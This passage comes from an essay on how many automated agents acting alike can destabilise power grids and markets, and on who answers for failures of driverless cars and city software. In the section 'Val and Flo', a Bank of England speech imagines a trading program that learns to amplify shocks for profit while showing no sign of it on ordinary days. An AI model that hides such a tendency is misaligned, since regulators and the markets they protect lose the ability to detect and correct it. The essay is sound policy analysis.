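| None | About −970,000 |
| A few of each kind | About −15,000 on average |
| Many | A growing number of runs fell to about −4.5 million |

A few such operators therefore helped a lot. But an operator that considers every option will occasionally make a large mistake, such as suddenly halving its output, and the others, acting one at a time, can correct only part of it. Once a run had fallen to the lowest level, it never recovered. Operators limited to small changes made small mistakes, which steadied the grid.

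This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the case that went wrong, "AI" means only a longer list of options, and no AI system took part. Real software that could consider every option might also be better at avoiding the worst ones. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and they acknowledge that the low score may be where this game normally settles. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and the model leaves out overloaded lines and spreading blackouts.

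In a later article for general readers, RAND said that operators without AI had struggled to understand unexpected moves by those with it. The working paper gives almost the opposite account, in which the operators without AI acted as a buffer. The article also described separate modelling of a very cold week in Europe, in which software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. RAND wants regulators to let companies test AI in controlled trials and to make power companies report where they use it. Such reporting is needed if the danger depends on how many operators use AI.

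### Batteries that move the price they respond to

Batteries can reduce one another's revenue solely through their effect on the price. Suppose the forecast is 150 euros per MWh at seven in the evening and 110 at eight, and every 100 MW that batteries sell in an hour lowers that hour's price by 10 euros. One 10 MW battery that sells at seven gets 149 euros per MWh, so its software correctly chooses seven. If 80 such batteries make the same choice, they sell 800 MW and the price falls to 70. They would earn more by selling 600 MW at seven and 200 MW at eight, because the price would then be 90 in both hours.

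If all the programs respond by switching to eight the next day, the price falls to 30 at eight and stays at 150 at seven. Nobody has withheld power or colluded, and buyers get some cheap electricity. But the grid's operator has to manage 800 MW of supply shifting from one hour to another, and may have to pay other plants to stand by in case it shifts again. Each program treats the price as unaffected by its own sales, which is nearly true when one battery switches hours but false when all 80 switch together.

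There are signs of this in Australia, though the evidence is thin. According to Observer, batteries now set the price in the National Electricity Market between 35% and 50% of the time in peak intervals. The same article describes a hypothetical 500 MW battery that seemed likely to earn about 400 million Australian dollars over a year and a half. When modellers included the battery's own effect on prices and the limited demand for its power, the expected earnings fell to a quarter of that. The article does not name the analysis behind these figures, and one of its two examples of new batteries in this market, at Collie in Western Australia, is on a separate grid. Other people can check the 35% to 50% share against AEMO's market data, but the 300 million dollar drop in earnings is a modelled result.

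### Rules for energy traders and for firms that control household devices

In 2024 the EU revised REMIT, and the new version has rules for algorithmic trading in wholesale energy. It defines this much as financial law does, so the rules cover software that places a battery's bids by itself. A company that trades this way must:

- test and monitor its systems, and have limits that prevent erroneous orders;
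- make sure that the systems do not create or contribute to a disorderly market;
- tell its national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, that it trades by algorithm;
- keep records, and describe its strategies, limits and tests if the regulator asks.

All 80 battery companies could meet these requirements and still sell at seven together, because each company tests only its own system. The duty to give information may be more useful, because a regulator that asked all 80 for their strategies could discover that 60 relied on the same price forecast. None of the 60 would know that the others were using it. Britain kept the older version of REMIT when it left the EU, so the 2024 changes do not apply there.

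REMIT also does not cover a charger that buys nothing on the wholesale market. The British government plans to require a licence for load control, which means turning household devices up or down remotely. The Energy Act 2023 gave ministers the power to do this. The energy regulator, Ofgem, would enforce the licence conditions, which are meant to protect customers and keep licensed companies' systems secure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would place stricter security duties on companies able to control 300 MW or more.

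About 43,000 of our chargers would reach that threshold. Three companies with 40,000 chargers each would all be below it, although together they could switch 840 MW. A threshold for each company makes sense against an attacker who breaks into one company's system. It is less suited to three separate programs responding to the same cheap rate.

### When an aggregator's software fails

Suppose an aggregator, a company that controls many homes' batteries as one, has sold 20 MW for an hour, but its software fails and the batteries deliver only 5 MW. EU law makes aggregators financially responsible for the imbalances they cause, so at 200 euros per MWh, the aggregator has to pay 3,000 euros for the missing 15 MWh. It owes this whether a person or a program made the mistake, and regardless of who wrote the software.

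This charge covers missing energy but not sudden jumps in demand. In Britain, companies settle their imbalances for each half-hour. An aggregator that started 100,000 chargers at midnight would use 350 MWh by half past. If it had bought exactly 350 MWh, it would owe nothing, even though the jump in the first second had caused a serious problem for the grid. So it saves no money by staggering the chargers' start times.

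Households can complain under their contracts if the aggregator empties their batteries or leaves their cars uncharged. People who lose power because of the failure may have no contract with the aggregator, and English law gives them limited help. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1972, a contractor carelessly cut a cable and left a steelworks without power for about 14 hours. The steelworks recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other work it could have done during the power cut. A shop that closed for an evening because of an aggregator's software would probably recover nothing for lost sales. If the blackout would not have happened without mistakes by three aggregators, the shop would also have to show which of them was legally responsible.

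### How sensible limits can feed a crash

Trading firms can also deepen a price fall together when each follows good advice. Suppose ten funds own the same shares, and each has promised to limit its losses by selling if the price falls far enough. The first sells after a fall of 5%, the second after 6%, and so on up to 14%, and each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. If bad news lowers the price by 5%, the first fund sells, which takes the fall to 6% and makes the second sell, and so on until the price is down 15%.

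If the limits had been two points apart, at 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the first fund's sale would have taken the fall to 6% and no other fund would have sold. The danger comes from how close together the limits are, which nobody can see from inside one firm. A supervisor who examined a single fund would think its limit looked prudent.

Something similar happened in August 2007, when several American funds that picked shares with mathematical models lost large sums within days, while the market as a whole moved little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo tested a simple strategy of the same type on real prices. With borrowed money, it would have lost about a quarter of its value in three days and regained most of the loss on the fourth. They concluded that one or more funds had probably sold a large portfolio in a hurry, which hurt the others because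 they held similar shares. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' accounts, so they had to infer who had sold.

### Val and Flo

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England asked how learning programs might add to this danger. He described two imaginary trading programs and stressed that he had seen nothing like them in the market.

The first, "Val", learns what assets are worth, then buys cheap ones and sells expensive ones. Val does well, so investors move money to it from human traders. Markets become more efficient but also more brittle, because a tiny change in prices might flip such a program from buying to selling. Image software can fail in a similar way, mistaking a panda for a gibbon after a tiny change to the picture. Hall expected firms to eventually settle on the best design, and the market to lose the variety that helps it absorb surprises.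 He called this an intuition, and thought AI might well make trading more varied at first.

The second, "Flo", studies what other traders are about to do. Flo could learn to make shocks worse because it makes the most money when markets are unstable, yet show no sign of this on an ordinary day. Hall suggested training such programs on the regulators' rules, testing them in simulated markets alongside other programs, and using stress tests to look for a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. A ban on destabilising conduct could in principle cover Flo's behaviour, but Val is a different problem, because a hundred copies of it could cause a crash while each was trying to trade at a fair price.

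### Do language models follow the crowd?

An experiment from the US Federal Reserve gives some reason to expect less herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models in classic experiments on herding in investment decisions. Participants in such experiments typically take turns trading an asset. Each has a private hint about the asset's value and can see what earlier participants did.

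Copying can be rational in such a situation. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, its price is fixed, and each hint is right 70% of the time. If the first two people buy, the third can infer that both had good hints. Even if the third person's own hint is bad, two good hints and one bad one still mean a 70% chance that the asset is good, so the third should buy too. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that, so they all buy regardless of their own hints. Economists call this an informational cascade. There is a 9% chance that the first two hints are both wrong, which could lead everyone into a bad purchase.

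The language models relied mainly on their own hints, following them 61% to 97% of the time, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). The financial professionals in the original experiment followed theirs 46% to 51% of the time. Cascades appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. However, when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, as a trading firm quite likely would, the models could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

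A more basic limit is that the experiment measures only whether agents copy one another, and agents can act alike without copying. If a hundred banks give the same news to the same model, all hundred copies may sell even if each relies entirely on its own analysis. The 80 batteries also acted alike without watching one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, when herding would matter most.

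Results in simulated markets depend heavily on the set-up. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models usually traded an asset at close to its true value in a game where people often create bubbles. The models' final earnings also varied less than people's, which suggests that their strategies were more similar. This looks rather like Hall's Val, which was also efficient but uniform. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which also studied trading by language models, concluded that it would be hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

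The European Central Bank (ECB) compared two kinds of program in the same simulated environment. Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to sudden mass exits, as in a bank run. Language models were less prone to these exits but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. A regulator who had seen only one of these experiments could badly misjudge how "AI traders" behave.

A simulation lets researchers repeat a crisis and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with the events of August 2007. But the researchers also decide who is in the market, what the agents know and how much a sale moves the price. Records from real markets reflect the actual traders and rules, but they usually lack a comparable case without the agents. So far, these records mostly cover agents that use fixed rules or older mathematical models, while the evidence on language models trading together comes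 from games. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) states that its simulated results are not forecasts of real crises.

### What the central banks are testing

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. A committee of MPs later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and told the MPs in April 2026 that it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

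In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will simulate language models that manage investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, and whether changing the models' surroundings could reduce the danger. The comparison should be valuable because the ten funds with loss limits crashed a market without using AI. BIS still listed the project as under way in late August.

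When the Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject on 19 November 2026, it judged that firms still appeared to make limited use of agents in systemically important functions (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). It also said that actions that each firm intended could still be destabilising in combination, and that authorities would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate.

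The committee also considered agents that work for consumers. Suppose a million savers each have £5,000 in one bank, and another bank offers an interest rate 0.1 percentage points higher. Moving would earn each saver £5 a year, so most people would not bother. Their agents might all move the money within an hour, and the first bank would lose £5 billion in deposits. Every agent would have served its owner, and no fraud check or spending limit would have stopped the transfers. The committee warned that such movements could leave firms and authorities less time to respond. It also wanted records of which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. These would help investigators reconstruct the withdrawals but would not slow them down. The committee noted that some banks had restricted outside agents' access to accounts.

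### Who could hold a duty for joint effects

It would be unfair to blame one saver's agent for the bank's £5 billion loss, or one car owner for the 700 MW. A duty to prevent a joint effect makes sense only for someone who can notice or change it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of a device | The settings on everything it sells | Defaults, such as a random delay |
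| Aggregator or trading firm | Its own devices or trades | Its own limits and timing |
| Supplier of a shared model or forecast | How many customers use it | Every customer's software, through an update |
| Grid operator or exchange | The total, as it happens | Reserves, delays and halts |
| Regulator | Whatever it can require the others to report | The rules for all of them |

The grid operator or exchange can best see the agents' combined effect. But if a grid operator were solely responsible, it would have to buy enough reserves to cover the jumps in demand caused by badly timed software, and all customers would pay for them, including those whose chargers waited. Britain's charger rule avoids this by making sellers prevent the jumps. Regulators can copy that approach where one simple setting solves the problem. It would not suit trading programs, because making them wait a random ten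 minutes before selling in a crisis would also delay the buyers who might end the crisis.

Current rules most often miss the supplier of shared software. In finance, Britain can supervise important suppliers directly as "critical third parties", and the Treasury added five more on 17 November 2026. The Financial Policy Committee said that this regime would only partly address the risks from the most advanced AI. The regime exists mainly to keep services running, rather than to prevent problems caused by software that works as designed, such as a forecast that sends 60 batteries to market at the same hour.

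A regulator could require such a supplier to report when its customers together control more than a set amount of power. With a threshold of 300 MW and batteries of 10 MW each, the supplier would have to report once its customers had more than 30 batteries, well before they had 60. The regulator could then ask the supplier to vary the forecasts, or at least to show what happens when every customer follows the same forecast.

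## Can a responsible party be found in a city? Evidence from driverless cars and traffic control

A regulator that wants to know why 60 batteries sold power at the same hour can start with the company that supplied their forecast. The starting point may be less clear after an accident on a city street, because the car's developer, its operator, the power company and several public bodies can all contribute to it. Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence on who is held accountable, because they fail in public and investigators have published detailed accounts.

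### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

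The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake in time to avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only make a crash less severe, so any emergency response then depended on Vasquez. She had been looking down for about five seconds, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

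| Party | What the NTSB found | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety driver | Her distraction was the probable cause | Criminal conviction and three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Poor risk assessment, little supervision of its drivers and no effective measures against inattention | A settlement with Herzberg's family and a ban on testing in Arizona, but no criminal charge |
| Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of testing | A recommendation that the state vet applications to test |

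The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, as a contributing factor.

Uber had made the safety driver's job harder. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and it had removed the second employee who used to ride in each test car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame.

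A prosecutor from a neighbouring county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had worked with the company. The prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Local prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that Uber shared the blame for the crash because it had left her alone in the car.

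In Schillemans's terms, the public got excellent information but much less debate and judgment about the company. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This probably encourages companies to speak openly to investigators, but it means somebody else has to hold them to account. No court ever required Uber to explain why it had removed the second employee. Elish's moral crumple zone describes the outcome fairly well, although Uber bore some of the consequences.

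### What Cruise did and what it reported

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors.

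The software's decision to pull over and the company's account of it raise separate questions. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a crash, and no employee chose to do it with a person under the car, but employees did choose what to tell regulators. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call the next morning in which employees told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, about the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the accident.

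| Who acted | Reason | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Unsafe performance, and misrepresenting safety information | Immediate suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, and at least two years of closer oversight |
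| Federal prosecutors | A false record in an investigation | $500,000, and three years under threat of prosecution |
| The injured pedestrian | Her injuries | A reported settlement of $8–12 million |

All three fines were for what Cruise reported, and they totaled about $2.1 million. *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* (Mathews, 2024) relies on an unnamed source for the settlement, so that amount is less certain than the fines. If it is right, the pedestrian received several times the combined fines.

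Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC ruling required it to explain why it should not pay the full amount. Neither sum would matter much to a company that had lost $9.2 billion before tax since 2016. NHTSA could impose more useful requirements, including regular reports on how many cars Cruise ran, its software updates and which traffic laws its cars broke.

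The suspension was a much heavier consequence. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave the cars' performance and the misrepresentation as separate grounds, so the DMV could have acted on the dragging alone. In the order, which the CPUC has published, the DMV connected the two by reasoning that Cruise, by leaving out the manoeuvre, had made it harder to judge whether its cars were safe. Cruise stopped operating nationwide. Within six months, General Motors had cut Cruise's annual budget by a billion dollars and replaced nearly all its managers, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

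The case shows that authorities can find a responsible party quickly when a licence names one. It also shows that a lie is much easier to punish than an unintended mistake by software.

### Waymo's cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut off electricity to about 30% of San Francisco. The failure spread to driverless taxis in several steps:

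1. Without power, traffic signals across the affected area went dark.
2. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. They can usually do this alone, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go.
3. With so many signals dark, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and the staff took longer to answer.
4. Cars that were waiting for an answer stood still at junctions and blocked other traffic.

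Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported Waymo's statement that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. The traffic jam could still have happened, because a queue forms when cars request help faster than remote staff can answer. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 100 arrive, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute, and after five minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes, at a junction where it may be holding up an ambulance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also affected mobile networks, which may have slowed communication between the cars and staff.

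The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported, in its account of a public hearing on 2 March 2026, that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled (SFCTA, 2026), but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800. The larger figure may count some cars more than once, or the smaller one may have been out of date. The consequences are better established. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters, including those going to the substation fire.

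The city had no direct control over the cars. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, but Lurie apparently learned this for certain only after 8 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A city with a less well-connected mayor might have had to rely on the company's emergency hotline, which took almost an hour to respond in one case.

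Many parties contributed to the jam, and Waymo named the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals as its main causes, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). This fairly explains the bad traffic across the city, but it explains less well why taxis stood in junctions waiting for Waymo's own staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. San Francisco has earthquakes, so a large power cut was easy to foresee. Only Waymo could decide how many people to employ or when to take its cars off the road.

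At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described changes to its software and staff training. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker looks after. The supervisors, San Francisco's elected legislators, could question the company but could not withdraw its licence, because in California that power belongs to the DMV and the CPUC.

In December 2025 a state regulator said it was looking into the incidents (Republic World, *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). In August 2026 the CPUC, which had at one point suspended Waymo's application, approved its expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of southern California (Engadget, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell,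 *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). This order followed incidents in which cars had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026) and was unrelated to the blackout. The order shows how fast a regulator can act against a company whose licence it controls, but neither it nor the CPUC's approval penalised Waymo for the stalled cars.

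### Britain names a company for each car

In all three cases the authorities had to work out afterwards who should answer for what. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the main responsibilities before a car goes on the road. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, a car may drive itself only if the government has authorised it, and every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for how the car drives, usually its manufacturer or software developer. The entity must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of meeting its obligations. This partly addresses, in advance, the problem of deployers that cannot pay. The cars must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. If a car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the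 fault or put right the harm, or withdraw the authorisation.

The law treats two kinds of journey differently. In a car that sometimes needs a driver, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so the company is responsible if it runs a red light. The user must still be fit to drive and must take over if the car signals them to with enough notice. The immunity ends when the notice period runs out, even if the user missed the signal. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

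A taxi with nobody at the wheel must have a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The operator and the authorised entity can be the same company, as they would be for Waymo. But if a taxi firm runs cars that another company built, the Act gives each company its own duties. After a blackout like San Francisco's, the operator would face questions about its remote staff, and the authorised entity about why the cars needed so much help.

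The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and a more serious offence if this contributes to a death or serious injury. A company that acted as Cruise did would commit a crime that Parliament wrote for such companies. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

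Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself must generally pay injured people first, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because it applies only to authorised cars and Uber's car was still a prototype that needed a safety driver. People who supervise tests in Britain can still face prosecution as drivers, even though attention is most likely to fade in that role.

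### California sends the ticket to the manufacturer

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. Under AB 1777, in effect since July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV.

The notice carries no fine of its own, but it creates a useful record. An ordinary ticket may persuade one driver to be more careful, while a record of notices can point to a fault across a fleet, because every car runs much the same software. If officers send 40 notices about the same kind of left turn, the DMV has good reason to suspect a fault in all the cars, and it can restrict the company's permit.

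AB 1777 also addresses some of the problems from the blackout. Manufacturers must keep a telephone line for emergency services, and when officials send an electronic message marking off an emergency area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. A company whose staff were as overloaded as Waymo's might miss that deadline, but the city would no longer depend on text messages to the company's chief executive.

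### City services where nobody has named the party

Most software in cities has no equivalent of an authorised entity. A council might buy a signal system from one company, connect it to another company's cameras and pay a contractor to maintain it. If the system holds buses at a junction for ten minutes, the council, the two companies and the contractor can each reasonably suspect one of the others.

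In a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, Daniele Chiffi and Stefano Moroni analysed responsibility for urban AI in terms of many hands, many things and many tasks. The signal system could involve all three. The many hands are the council, the suppliers and the contractor. The things include cameras, detectors buried in the road and older controllers, and one broken detector could cause the delay even though the AI works as designed. The system may also have several tasks, such as reducing queues, giving priority to buses and clearing the way for ambulances. A different department might be responsible for each task, and improving one could harm another.

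These categories help explain why simply copying Britain's Act would not be enough. A driverless car has one main task, and its maker controls most of what affects its performance. A council could still name one official to answer for the whole signal system, but to be more than someone to blame, that official would need the right to inspect the suppliers' equipment and to settle conflicts between departments.

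Evidence from Canada suggests that cities often lack this kind of control. Sieber (2026) found in *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* that local AI governance relied on outsourced systems, that federal and provincial policies had limited impact on municipalities, and that residents took little part. In *The status quo* (2026), Jieutsa used interviews with eleven city managers in Quebec to examine why cities continue to let technology shape how they are run after the criticism of earlier "smart city" projects. Jieutsa found no openly stated ideology behind this and attributed it to several structural factors, including the benefits that cities expect from AI.

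Eleven managers in one province cannot represent cities in general, and they may describe their own reasons too favorably. But the finding fits the signal example. If a city comes to depend on software through a series of sensible purchases, there may never be a meeting where anyone asks who is responsible for the result.

### What the public registers tell residents

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they use. A typical entry describes a system's purpose, what data it uses, how it processes that data, how people oversee it and what risks the city has considered. It also gives a contact in the city administration. One of Amsterdam's first entries covered the cameras that check for unpaid parking.

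A contact is a useful start because it tells residents where to send complaints. The registers are less helpful for judging a system, because they describe what a city intends. Even an accurate entry may not show how often the system makes mistakes or who is worse off because of it. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the registers for covering mostly uncontroversial systems and leaving out some of the more troubling ones. A register also gives residents no new right to an answer or an appeal.

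### Can a resident contest a signal plan?

Suppose a city's software retimes the lights on a main road. The change saves 3,000 drivers an average of 20 seconds each in the busiest hour, or nearly 17 hours in total. It also makes one turn slower, so 150 cars an hour start cutting through a residential street. The change counts as a success in the city's figures, but a resident who wants the old timings back has as good a claim to an answer as the parents at the school crossing.

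In England, a resident's rights depend on how the council redirects traffic onto her street. If it wanted to make the street one-way, it would normally have to publish a proposed traffic order and consider objections. It can usually change the timing of the lights without doing either, even though this could send the same cars past her door.

Since 2004, English law has required local traffic authorities to appoint a traffic manager to help them keep traffic moving. But the new timings do keep traffic moving, so the manager may have done the job well. The resident can request documents, complain to her councillor or ask a court to review the decision. A court would mostly consider whether the council had acted lawfully, and the case could easily cost more than she can afford.

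European law is of little help. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but only if the decision significantly affects them as individuals. The right also excludes the category that covers road traffic and energy supply. Safety components in that category go into national registers instead of the EU's public database. A resident refused a loan by software would therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than one whose street had filled with cars.

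In all these examples, somebody had enough control to be held responsible. Uber decided how many people to put in its cars, Waymo decided how many remote staff to employ, and the council decided what its signals should try to reduce. The main problem was that nobody had named the responsible party in advance, or that the law had named someone without making them answer to the people affected. A council could fix much of this without new technology. It could name an official for each signal plan, publish the expected change in traffic on every nearby street, and try the plan for three months before making it permanent. If residents objected during the trial, the official would have to reply with reasons, and the elected council could order a return to the old timings.
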